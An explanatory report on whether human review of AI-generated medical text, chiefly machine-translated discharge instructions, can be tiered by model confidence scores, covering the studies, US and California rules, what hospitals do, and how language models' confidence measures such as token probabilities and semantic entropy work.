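# Human review of AI-generated medical text in tiers set by model confidence

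## The texts, the reviewers and the argument for confidence tiers

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use AI systems to translate discharge instructions, draft replies to patients and summarise visits. Qualified reviewers are scarce, so each organisation has to decide how closely someone checks each text before a patient or clinician relies on it. One proposal is to base that decision on a confidence score that software attaches to each text. Experts would correct the texts with low scores, and the texts with high scores would go out after a quick look or none.

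In the United States, much of the demand comes from translation. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) cites a census estimate that about 25 million people speak English less than "very well". Professional translators sometimes return a document in 90 to 120 minutes, but they more often take several days, and by then the patient has gone home.

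One sentence from an emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco shows the parts of such a scheme. In it, a physician diagnosed epilepsy with breakthrough seizures and told the patient to resume two anti-seizure drugs, zonisamide and carbamazepine, and to take a third, clonazepam, for one week as a "bridge". For *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the sentence into simplified Chinese. The diagnosis became "seizure of seizure", and the third drug became something like "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians judged the translation inadequate and the risk to a patient life-threatening.

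The researchers then ran the pair of sentences through COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model, which scores a translation against its source without needing a correct translation for comparison. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and the researchers divided that range into three bands. The label described the meaning as consistent with the source for scores above 0.101, mostly retained for scores between 0.072 and 0.101, and only partly preserved, with significant parts missing, for scores below 0.072. The epilepsy sentence fell into the lowest band. Thirty physicians who knew no Chinese saw the label and had to decide whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. About 80% correctly refused.

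Those physicians could only release the translation or withhold it. A hospital with the same scores could also send sentences in the lowest band to a translator. In the study, the translator would have read four of the 28 sentences, including the dangerous one.

### The texts

Discharge instructions fall between ordinary administration, such as booking an appointment, and clinical work, such as proposing a diagnosis. The California Assembly's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, uses the term "clinical-adjacent" for administrative tasks where gains in efficiency can have clinical effects. Its examples are draft clinical notes and messages to patients about medical issues. Writing a message that tells a patient when to restart a blood thinner involves no new medical decision, but a mistake in the message can undo a decision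 already made.

Translations are the largest concern here, and some need more fresh checking than others. A translator can correct a template once and the hospital can reuse it for years, but free text about one patient is new each time and has to be checked each time. Of the 34 discharge instructions that Martos and colleagues took from Seattle Children's Hospital, 27 were templated, six were free text and one mixed the two. Patient education leaflets, like templates, can mostly be corrected once and reused.

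Portal replies are the short answers that patients receive through a hospital's messaging system. At UC San Diego Health, software from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, drafts some of them. The health system tells patients that a named physician reviewed and edited the message, according to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Visit summaries condense a consultation or a hospital stay, and some health systems also generate these automatically.

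Radiology reports are a borderline case. The California paper classes image interpretation as diagnosis, so an AI system that writes the findings is doing clinical work. A translation or plain-language version of a report that a radiologist has signed is more like a visit summary.

### The reviewers

Reviewers can catch only the errors they have the means to check for. A qualified translator checks a translation against its source. *§ 92.4 Definitions* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (the law against discrimination in health programmes), defines a qualified translator as someone who has shown proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can handle specialised vocabulary accurately and impartially, and follows the profession's ethics. Such a person will see a missing sentence or a wrong word, but may not know how the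 error would affect the patient. In Martos and colleagues' study, two pediatricians rescored the errors whose clinical impact the translators were unsure of. A translator also cannot be expected to notice a wrong dose in the English original, because they check the translation against it.

Bilingual clinicians have the opposite strengths. They can tell that a mistranslated symptom would delay a call to the cardiologist, and they can question the source text. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues suggest that linguists may put more weight on completeness and grammar, while clinicians and family caregivers may care more about clinical meaning, regardless of sentence structure. But clinicians can disagree with each other, and the three bilingual physicians who rated risk for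 Mehandru and colleagues had to meet to settle their differences. Speaking the language also doesn't meet the legal standard for written work, because the federal definition of qualified bilingual staff covers only oral help.

Whoever wrote the note knows the patient and the intended meaning, so that person, or the clinician in charge, is the natural reviewer for an English portal reply or visit summary. Errors that are not visible in the text are hard for this reviewer to catch. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) lists clinically meaningful omissions and mistranslations hidden by fluent output among the recurring pitfalls of AI-written health text. A summary that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and the reviewer will notice only by remembering the allergy or opening the record.

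Writers who cannot read the target language often check a machine translation by backtranslation, which means machine-translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Mehandru and colleagues describe this signal as noisy because the second translation adds errors of its own and can also correct errors from the first. The practice matters because clinicians use these tools. In Mehandru and colleagues' study, 17% of physicians reported using Google Translate monthly when writing discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often.

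### The terms

Review depth is how much human checking a text gets before use. It can be none, a check of a sample, a quick read, full correction against the source, or full correction followed by a second expert's review. Full correction of a machine translation by a qualified translator is called post-editing.

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an AI-produced text, or part of one, is to be right. Systems score units of different sizes. COMET-QE scored single sentences. Language IO (2026), a translation vendor, describes scoring segments, and Propio, a language-services company, scores each file "to determine if review is needed". The size of the unit also affects the error rate. In the Spanish AI translations that Martos and colleagues examined, 7% of sections (passages of roughly 30 to 80 words) had an error that could affect care, compared with 8 of 34 whole instructions,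 or nearly a quarter.

A confidence band is a range of scores to which an organisation assigns one review depth. A consequence tier sets review depth by the text's purpose and the possible effects of an error, regardless of score. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, describes a start-up, Opalite Health, that treats routine reminders as low risk, nonurgent clinical discussions as medium and complex or sensitive conversations as high, and flags the medium and high groups for human review. The two methods can assign the same document different review depths. A surgical consent form belongs in the top consequence tier even if its translation scores very well, and a garbled notice about clinic opening hours can fall in the lowest confidence band.

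A clinically important error is one that could change what a patient or clinician does. Clumsy phrasing might have no such effect. Martos and colleagues graded errors on a scale from 1 to 5, including 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care), 3 (delays care) and 5 (no effect), and counted grades 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. One translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding, where the original had a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. Another dropped the instruction to take rescue medication. A researcher quoted by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, gives the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food".

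An escaped error is one that reaches the reader, either because nobody reviewed the text or because the reviewer missed the error. Confidence tiers directly affect the first kind, since they determine which texts are reviewed. They reduce the second kind only if reviewers read more carefully when they have fewer texts to review.

### The argument

The case for confidence tiers starts from the observation that reviewers who check all text equally spend much of their time on text that needs little correction. Experts who revised machine translations for *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical language models, changed 4.8% of the words on average, ranging from 1.0% for Spanish to 12.1% for German, though the German figure includes formatting and encoding fixes. If translators spend most of their time confirming sentences that were already right, it makes sense to look for a way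 to find the others first. Language IO promises reviewers a "focused queue" of lower-confidence or higher-risk segments, and Briva-Iglesias lists "confidence-aware escalation" as a useful safeguard for AI systems that handle patient messages. The full argument has five premises.

1. The score ranks texts by their chance of containing an error that matters. It need not be an accurate probability. It only has to put the dangerous texts nearer the bottom of the list than the sound ones, as COMET-QE did with the epilepsy sentence. There is some reason to expect this, since developers train quality-estimation models on people's judgements of translations or on the amount of editing that translations needed.

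2. A band's error rate, measured on one set of texts, holds for the texts it is later used on. Any rule of the form "above this score, no review" rests on an earlier sample. Mehandru and colleagues chose their cut-offs using 125 sentences from simulated conversations between patients and physicians, then applied them to discharge instructions. A hospital that measures its bands on its own documents, with the same model and the same languages, has better grounds for expecting the rate to carry over.

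3. The errors left in the lightly reviewed band are few and mild enough to accept. The fair standard here is what patients get from people, which is also imperfect. In Spanish, Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 10 of 148 sections for the AI and in 10 of 148 for the professionals (the AI did clearly worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali). In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a hospital's own medical translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's output across Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

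4. Reviewers catch the errors in what they are sent. Brewster and colleagues had professional linguists post-edit ChatGPT-4o translations into six languages, and blinded raters generally scored the results as highly as fully professional translations, and often higher. A defender of tiers can add that someone with ten doubtful texts to read may bring more attention to each than someone with a hundred mostly clean ones.

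5. The time saved gives patients something they would otherwise lack. According to Brewster and colleagues, hospitals frequently provide written materials only in English, so the realistic alternative to a lightly checked translation may be none. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in health interpreting, cites a study reporting that any language assistance improves comprehension, adherence and satisfaction compared with ad hoc efforts. Savings can be large. Haynes reports that interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, and now spend 5 to 10 minutes reviewing a machine draft. They still review every draft, so that gain comes from the drafting. Confidence tiers would add to it by letting some drafts through with less.

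The conclusion is that an hour of review prevents more harm when the score directs it.

The number of faulty texts a reviewer corrects in an hour is roughly *n* × *p* × *c*, where *n* is the number of texts reviewed in that hour, *p* is the share of those texts with a clinically important error, and *c* is the share of faulty texts in which the reviewer finds and fixes the error. The confidence score affects this number through *p*. Multiplying the number by the average harm per faulty text gives the harm prevented.

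Suppose a hospital produces 100 translated instructions a day, ten of them with an important error, and has one hour of a translator's time each day to review them. Brewster and colleagues' linguists took an average of 7.1 minutes to post-edit a text of about 75 words, so the translator can review eight texts in the hour. Suppose the translator fixes 90% of the faulty texts they read. If the hospital picks the eight at random, *p* is 0.10 and the translator fixes an average of 0.72 faulty texts a day. If the hospital picks the eight lowest-scoring texts and half of them are faulty, *p* is 0.50 and the translator fixes 3.6. These figures are invented, except for those on post-editing, but a fivefold gain from the same hour shows why the proposal is attractive.

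In the better of the two scenarios, more than six faulty texts a day still reach patients, nearly all of them among the 92 that nobody read. For a hospital that already leaves most of its translations unread, the comparison is fair and the tiers are an improvement. A hospital that now has a translator read all 100 would miss more errors than it does today, so the case for tiers there depends much more on how mild the remaining errors are and on what patients gain from the hours saved. Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat. A hospital that already sorts its documents by how serious an error would be would want to know how much the confidence score adds to that.

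## How health organisations decide how closely to review

Most health organisations that have publicly described their practice either decide how closely to review text by the consequences of an error or have someone check everything. US federal law also bases review on the text and its use, without using a model's confidence score.

A hospital can assign a consequence tier before any software runs, because the tier depends on the type of document, such as a consent form or a parking reminder. It can assign a confidence band only after the software has produced and scored an output. Changing the translation model therefore doesn't change the tier, and an auditor can check from the document type whether staff followed the policy. A confidence band can shift with a new model, a new language or an update to the scoring software. But a consequence tier cannot separate a good translation of a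 discharge instruction from a bad one, so both get the same level of review.

### The federal rule on machine translation

The main US rule on review is section 92.201 of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which binds health programmes that receive federal money. Its text appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. Under paragraph (c)(3), a hospital or insurer may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any of these conditions holds:

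- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English proficiency;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The first two conditions depend on what the text is for. The third is closer to a confidence score, since software is more likely to make mistakes with technical or figurative language. But staff can judge it from the English before the text is translated, and it still applies if the translation gets a high score. The epilepsy instruction from San Francisco meets all three conditions because the patient's treatment depends on it, a wrong drug could be dangerous, and "bridge" is a figure of speech. Even if COMET-QE had put the Chinese version in its top band, a translator would still have had to review it.

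Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a law firm's guide for healthcare organisations, expects many healthcare documents to meet at least one of the rule's conditions for human review. The rule still leaves a lower tier of text that needs no human check. According to Nguyen, someone asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) during the drafting to require a human check of all machine translation, but the department declined.

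HHS first proposed the rule in August 2022. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, an article in the language-industry trade publication Slator, reports the department's reasoning that machine translation had improved, but that the studies it reviewed had found error rates too high for real use. Those studies predate ChatGPT. A defender of confidence tiers can fairly argue that the reasoning is now weaker for Spanish, because Martos and colleagues found that the AI matched professionals on clinically impactful errors. The reasoning holds up better for Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, where the AI fell short. The regulation imposes the same duty for every language.

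In a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained how the department interprets the rule. The letter is advice and does not bind the public. It adds that in an emergency, staff may have to use a machine translation before anyone can check it, for example when an emergency medical technician has to treat a patient urgently and has no other language help. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. No translator has to review text that meets none of the three conditions, but the office says that patients should get a warning that it may contain errors.

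On machine translation, the letter repeats the three conditions and adds the emergency case and the warning. It contains no general ban on substituting AI for a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts, although Haynes reads it that way.

Neither the regulation nor the letter specifies how closely the translator has to read. The letter calls the translator's task proofreading and gives its purpose as ensuring accuracy. Under an earlier version of the department's position, which Slator also reported, a machine translation was enough on its own only if a qualified translator had reviewed it for accuracy and edited it as needed. A translator who skims a high-scoring file and approves it would have trouble defending that as review under any of these descriptions. But the department has set no minimum time or method, so a hospital may be legally able to have a translator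 read everything and use a confidence score to decide which texts to read more slowly.

The word "critical" is also undefined. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer who has advised federal and state agencies, told Haynes that the rules clearly require a human but do not specify which conversations are critical, so each health system decides for itself. If a patient complains, the department judges whether that decision was reasonable. Under the regulation, it must give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the communication, and consider how effective the organisation's written procedures are. A hospital using confidence bands would therefore have to justify them mainly by the purpose of the texts.

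Section 92.201 is still in force. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that an October 2025 court order struck down only provisions related to gender identity in the same set of regulations and left the rest in place. In July 2026 HHS also stopped treating policies with a discriminatory effect, but no discriminatory intent, as violations of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law on which language-access duties are based. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that this change applies only to Title VI. Hospitals therefore still have a duty to have a translator review the text, but the government has given up one way of acting against those with inadequate language services.

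### California's rules

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), available in the AGORA archive of AI laws, regulates AI-written messages to patients. When a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical information, the message must open with a notice that AI generated it and must explain how to reach a human. These requirements do not apply to messages about scheduling, billing and other administrative matters, or to messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), prepared for a meeting in August, lists the bill as existing law.

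AB 3030 does not require review. An organisation can send an unreviewed reply to a patient's question about a rash if it includes the notice. A reviewed message is exempt from the notice only if the reviewer holds a health licence or certificate, which is narrower than Nguyen's description of the exemption as covering messages that a human has reviewed. The federal rule has a different test for reviewers. If a language model translates a discharge instruction into Spanish and a hospital translator corrects it, the translator's work satisfies the federal rule. However, a translator without a health licence or certificate does not seem to count under AB 3030, so the hospital may still have to print the notice. If a physician who reads no Spanish approves the text instead, the hospital has not met the federal rule.

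The exemption also creates an incentive for cursory review. If a physician's ten-second glance counts as review, the message can go out without the notice, and the patient has less reason to question it.

A second bill, AB 1242, would have gone further on translation. According to Nguyen, this bill on language access in state services would have excluded AI without human review from its definitions of "qualified translator" and "translation". Nguyen described it as pending in May 2026, but it has not become law. A committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' legislative tracker, *AB 1242* (2025).

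The federal rule on machine translation does not cover portal replies or visit summaries that are written in English and never translated, and AB 3030 requires only a notice if no licensed provider has read them. Under these two rules, a Californian clinic could use a confidence score to decide which English replies a physician reads and which go out with the notice, but it could not do the same with translated discharge instructions.

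### What the organisations do

Haynes's brief, which the California Health Care Foundation published in March 2026, describes six organisations in the state. Five use or are testing machine drafts of written translations, and a person reviews the drafts in all five.

Children's Hospital Los Angeles has gone furthest with AI translation. About 70% of its patients speak Spanish. Staff paste a document into a web platform from Jaide Health, a translation start-up, and the software returns a Spanish draft for an interpreter to correct and finalise. The hospital began with summaries of outpatient visits and later added inpatient discharge summaries. All of its interpreters now use the system for written discharge instructions. The work on one discharge fell from about two hours to between 5 and 10 minutes.

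Judging by those times, the hospital's review is probably a much lighter check than the post-editing in Brewster and colleagues' study, even though both put a human in the loop. *¿Cómo Se Dice?*, a KFF Health News article on California's plans for AI translation, reports that a professional might need three hours to translate 1,600 words. At that speed, the hospital's original two hours of translation would cover about 1,000 words. An interpreter who checks 1,000 words in 5 to 10 minutes covers 100 to 200 words a minute, which is close to ordinary reading speed and leaves little time to compare each sentence with the English. Brewster and colleagues' linguists, at their pace, would have taken an hour and a half. The comparison is rough, because some of the original two hours may have gone on formatting, and interpreters who see the same stock phrases every day can check them faster than linguists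 who are new to a text.

Jaide has also evaluated the drafts using feedback from the hospital's interpreters, and found more than 99% of Spanish discharge summaries "medically acceptable". Its rubric has translators label each edit as stylistic, a matter of clarity or a critical error of meaning, and most of the edits were stylistic. Jaide was assessing its own product, and the figure covers only Spanish. A summary also counts as acceptable if the interpreters miss an error in it, and they may be making these judgements during a check of 5 to 10 minutes.

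Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it is not enough to decide whether the hospital could stop reading the summaries. Up to ten of every 1,000 would be unacceptable, and the hospital cannot tell from the percentage which ones. It now finds them by having an interpreter read every summary. A confidence score that reliably placed those ten among the lowest 100 would make most of that reading unnecessary. The first premise of the argument for confidence tiers is that a score can do this.

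Contra Costa Health, a county system, employs 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities and has to cover more than a dozen languages, some as rare as Khmu. It is piloting tools in its Epic records system that draft translations for people to review. County policy requires a human in the loop for all direct communication with patients, but clinicians have limited discretion in emergencies, for instance to share lab results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. The HHS letter allows a similar exception on the condition that a translator checks the translation later, but Haynes mentions no such check.

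The Health Plan of San Joaquin, an insurer, uses software with a translation memory, a store of sentences that the plan has translated before. Tools of this kind commonly show how closely a new source sentence matches a stored one, but this score does not measure the chance that the new translation is right. Human translators at the plan review every machine draft. Asian Health Services in Oakland, which serves patients in 14 languages, has qualified multilingual staff review all AI translations of its forms and outreach material.

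California's Health and Human Services Agency is testing language models, with human review, to translate web content, benefit forms and presentations into more than a dozen languages. When the agency was still looking for contractors, a spokesperson told KFF Health News that human editors would oversee and edit the translations. The agency already ranks its documents by importance. A 2023 policy requires its departments to translate all "vital" documents, such as application forms and eligibility notices, into at least the five most common languages among Californians with limited English. Its leaders told Haynes that they trust accuracy figures more when vendors break them down by language and type of content. As an illustration, they described a model that is 95% accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but less than 80% accurate on behavioural health material in Hmong or Tagalog.

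The sixth organisation, Aliados Health, supports 14 community health centres and is setting up a committee to decide on acceptable uses before it deploys AI translation. One of its clinicians explained the thinking to Haynes: "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That responsibility may explain the general caution as well as the law does. A clinician answerable for every text has a reason to want every text checked, and a high score from the software would be little comfort after a serious translation error.

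### Tiers by risk

Of the organisations that Haynes describes, the start-up Opalite Health has the most explicit tiers. Medium- and high-risk content, which includes all clinical discussion, goes to the customer's own staff or to certified interpreters, who can correct a translation during the conversation. The system flags this content automatically and can misjudge the risk. A reminder for a colonoscopy appointment looks routine, but it may include an instruction to stop a blood thinner five days before. A hospital that sorts by document type has the same problem if its templates have a free-text box.

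Haynes also sketches a framework for policymakers and labels it hypothetical. It has three columns, which the table turns into rows.

| Treatment | Examples | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human interpreter mandatory | Informed consent, end-of-life discussions, behavioural health visits, a new cancer diagnosis, emergency care for stroke or sepsis | Current rules assume a qualified human; mistakes carry high legal and clinical risk; nuance and trust matter |
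| AI with human review | Discharge instructions for complex conditions such as heart failure, preparation for a procedure, routine follow-up in primary care | AI can draft and a person can check clinical correctness and reading level |
| AI only | Appointment reminders, directions, portal messages about nonurgent issues, mass outreach, general health education | Little clinical content; the main risk is confusion; staff can check a template once and reuse it |

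Most of the first row concerns spoken conversation, where nobody can correct a sentence before the patient hears it. For written text, the choice is mostly between the other two rows. The "AI only" row still involves human work, because Haynes assumes that a person checks the material when the organisation creates it.

The framework is weakest on nonurgent portal messages. A nonurgent message can still tell a patient to halve a tablet from next week. Accuracy is essential in that instruction, so the federal rule would require a translator to review a machine translation of it. Opalite is stricter than the framework because it sends nonurgent clinical discussions to a human. The disagreement is over what "nonurgent" implies. The term describes how soon a patient needs an answer, and a wrong answer can be just as harmful when the message is nonurgent.

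Haynes recommends that providers set "clear internal thresholds" for review. These thresholds list which communications need a certified interpreter and which can use AI with a human check, but they contain no numbers.

### How a score-based workflow runs

A hospital that used confidence scores to decide how closely to review text would have to make several decisions that it could avoid by setting tiers by the consequences of an error. Suppose software has translated a 20-sentence discharge instruction into Vietnamese. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1.

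The software first splits the document into sentences and scores each one. These scores can direct a translator to possible errors, but they can miss problems that span several sentences. If sentence 4 gives a drug's brand name and sentence 12 gives its generic name, both sentences may be correct and score well, but the patient may think there are two drugs to take.

The hospital then has to turn 20 scores into one decision about the document. Suppose that 19 sentences score 0.95 and the remaining one, about when to restart a blood thinner, scores 0.30. The average is about 0.92, so a hospital that releases everything above 0.90 would release this document despite the doubtful sentence. The longer the document, the less a single low score reduces the average.

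Using the lowest score instead of the average avoids this, because the document then counts as 0.30. However, long documents will then nearly always go to review. If each sentence has a 5% chance of a low score, independently of the others, a document of 5 sentences has a 23% chance of having at least one, and a document of 20 sentences has a 64% chance. A hospital whose discharge papers run to several pages would send nearly all of them to translators and save little time. As a compromise, it could count how many sentences fall below the cut-off, or give more weight to sentences that contain a dose or a date.

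Another option is to drop the document score and show translators only the low-scoring sentences. This saves the most time, but the translator can no longer check whether the rest of the document is consistent or complete. It is also hard to reconcile with the federal regulation, which requires a qualified translator to review "the translation", since the translator might see only one sentence in 20.

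A hospital can set the cut-off for review at a fixed score, ideally one above which a sample of its own texts had an acceptable error rate. The number of texts below that score varies from day to day, and on a busy day there can be more than the translators have time to read. Alternatively, the hospital can send translators only as many of the lowest-scoring texts as they can get through, as in the earlier example of a hospital with one hour a day. This keeps the workload within the translators' time, but a document they would have read on a quiet Sunday may go out unread on Monday with the same score and the same errors, which patients could reasonably find arbitrary.

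Organisations then need to decide how closely to review each band. Reviewers might fully correct text in the lowest band, quickly read text in the middle band, and check a small sample from the top band after release. The right reviewer depends on why a sentence scored badly, not just on its band. A translator can fix a sentence that the software mistranslated, but if the English was full of abbreviations that only the ward understands, the clinician who wrote the note needs to review it.

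Finally, the hospital needs overrides, rules that set the depth of review regardless of the score. It might require full correction of every consent form and of every text in a language for which it has not tested the scores. It might also let any clinician request a full review. For emergencies, it would need a rule that lets staff release a translation at once and have a translator check it afterwards. Overrides let the hospital account for the consequences of an error as well as the model's confidence, and it can combine the two in other ways too.

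In the United States, the three conditions in the federal regulation require a human translator to review most machine-translated clinical text, whatever its confidence score. A hospital that had its translator read only the eight lowest-scoring of its 100 daily discharge instructions would probably be breaking the rule on most of the other 92. It could still use the scores to order the queue and decide how much time the translator spends on each text. Hospitals can use scores to skip review altogether only for text outside the three conditions, such as parking directions, where a missed error does little harm. Most of the reading time that confidence tiers could save is on discharge instructions, and US hospitals cannot lawfully save all of it.

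None of the six organisations in Haynes's brief reports a numeric cut-off, and neither the federal rule nor AB 3030 contains one. The vendors Propio and Language IO make claims about their own products, but these do not show how often a hospital releases high-scoring texts unread or how many errors get through. Mehandru and colleagues published numeric bands for an experiment, not as a hospital's policy. None of this evidence includes bands published by a health organisation, though some hospitals may well use them under a vendor contract without publishing them. To judge such a scheme, an outsider would need its cut-offs, the share of texts in each band for each language, and the number of clinically important errors that translators found when they checked a sample from the top band.

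## What a language model's own confidence measures

The first premise of the argument for confidence tiers is that a score ranks dangerous texts below sound ones. A hospital can get the score from separate software, such as the quality-estimation model in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, or from the language model that wrote the text. With the second option, the hospital does not have to buy, test and maintain another system. But a language model can produce a score in several ways, and the resulting scores measure different things.

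### Probabilities of words and sentences

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source, the instructions and the text so far, then picks one. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the token it picked. Software can read this number with almost no extra computation, but only if the model's provider makes it available. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on exam questions but could not include Claude or Gemini, whose interfaces did not provide token probabilities in mid-2024.

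The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities:

*p*(text) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × … × *p*(token *N* | all earlier tokens)

The probability of a translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the source text. Because each token's probability is below 1, the product shrinks as the text grows. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token text has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token text has a probability of 0.006. A hospital that ranked its translations by this number would mostly be ranking them by length.

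The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

(1/*N*) × [log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2 | token 1) + … + log *p*(token *N* | all earlier tokens)]

Converted back from logarithms, this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for both texts. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is 1 divided by that mean, so a high perplexity indicates an unlikely text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction for length has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. It in effect assumes that long texts are no more uncertain than short ones.

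Averaging also dilutes a single doubtful word. Suppose that in a 100-token instruction, the dose is one token with a probability of 0.05 and every other token has a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.96, compared with 0.99 if the dose were as likely as the other tokens. A harmless text with slightly unusual phrasing throughout could easily get 0.96 too.

### Asking the model

Anyone using a chatbot can ask it how sure it is. Bentegeac and colleagues told each model to give the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues first had the model answer and explain its answer, then showed it that answer in a second prompt and asked for a confidence rating.

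Stated confidence works with any model, and a clinician can read it without training. However, the model generates a number such as "95" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match the probabilities behind the answer.

Another method, P(True), also questions the model but does not use its written reply. The software collects several answers to the same question, shows them to the model as alternatives, and prompts it to judge whether one proposed answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". Kuhn and colleagues took the method from earlier work by Saurav Kadavath and others. Like the scores in the previous section, P(True) requires access to token probabilities, but it uses them to estimate whether the answer is right.

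### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. To compute a self-consistency score, software runs the prompt several times and measures how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs recommend the same drug, the score is 0.8. Counting is easy when the answer is a letter or a drug name, but two correct translations of a sentence will often differ in wording, and software that looks for exact matches will treat them as a disagreement.

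Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

In this invented example, a model translates "take with food" into Spanish and spreads its probability over three renderings.

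| Rendering | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tómelo con comida | Take it with food | 0.45 |
| Tómelo con alimentos | Take it with food | 0.40 |
| Tómelo como comida | Take it as food | 0.15 |

The entropy over the three wordings is −(0.45 log 0.45 + 0.40 log 0.40 + 0.15 log 0.15), or about 1.01 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outcomes. The model therefore looks almost completely undecided, although "con comida" and "con alimentos" give the patient the same instruction. Grouping those two wordings leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and lowers the entropy to about 0.42 nats. The remaining entropy reflects the uncertainty that matters to the patient, a 15% chance of being told to take the medicine as a meal.

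Kuhn and colleagues group renderings with a smaller language model that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Two sentences share a group only if each follows from the other. They checked 300 of the model's judgements by hand on two sets of general questions, and about 93% and 95% were correct. The software then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. When a provider hides the probabilities, the software can use the share of samples in each group instead.

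The software can wrongly separate answers or wrongly group them together. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the launch of a television service, where some of the model's answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. "Every 12 hours" and "twice a day" could cause the same problem in a discharge instruction. Wrongly grouping answers together is worse. If the software judged "con comida" and "como comida" to mean the same, all three renderings would fall into one group and the entropy would be zero.

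A more basic problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose it writes "Tómelo como comida" in all ten runs. The agreement is 100%, the semantic entropy is zero, and the token probabilities will probably be high. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not cover this case. It is meant to detect errors that vary from one run to the next, as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar one. Clinical shorthand could easily produce consistent errors. On some wards "MS" stands for morphine sulfate, and a model that always expands it to magnesium sulfate will be wrong there every time.

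### Wording, truth, fidelity and harm

A score can track how likely the wording is, whether the content is true, whether it matches the source, or how much harm an error would do. These are often correlated, so it is easy to mistake a score for one as measuring another.

Token and sequence probabilities measure how likely the wording is. They fall when something can be phrased well in many ways or when a correct term is rare. Semantic entropy removes much of the effect of phrasing. Researchers have mostly tested both semantic entropy and P(True) on questions that have a true answer.

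Reviewers, however, judge translations and summaries against the source. Suppose a physician types 5,000 mg of amoxicillin instead of 500 mg. A faithful translation would keep the dangerous dose, but the model may well give a higher probability to 500 mg, because the usual dose probably appears far more often in its training text. That translation would be unfaithful, but it would help the patient by silently correcting the error. If the physician had chosen an unusual dose deliberately, the same kind of change would harm the patient, and the score would be just as high.

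A faithful summary also preserves how certain the source is. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models keep the hedging in clinical notes when they write handoff summaries for other clinicians or plain-language versions for patients. It treats turning a hedged statement into a certain one as the most clinically concerning distortion. A summary that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" reads more smoothly than the original, and a model can still assign the shorter phrase a high probability.

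None of the scores described so far takes harm into account. A 10% chance of error gets the same score in a greeting as in an insulin dose. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) similarly criticize how researchers count errors in orthodontic advice from chatbots. A plain count treats an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol alike, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. The first premise is about errors that matter, so a score that caught many clumsy phrases but missed one wrong dose would not satisfy it, even if it performed well overall.

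### Omissions and long texts

Omissions are hard to score because most of these methods start from what the model wrote. If a visit summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, there are no tokens for the allergy and so no token probabilities to check. The software could ask the model to rate its summary against the source note. But if the model treated the allergy as unimportant when writing the summary, it may do the same when rating the summary.

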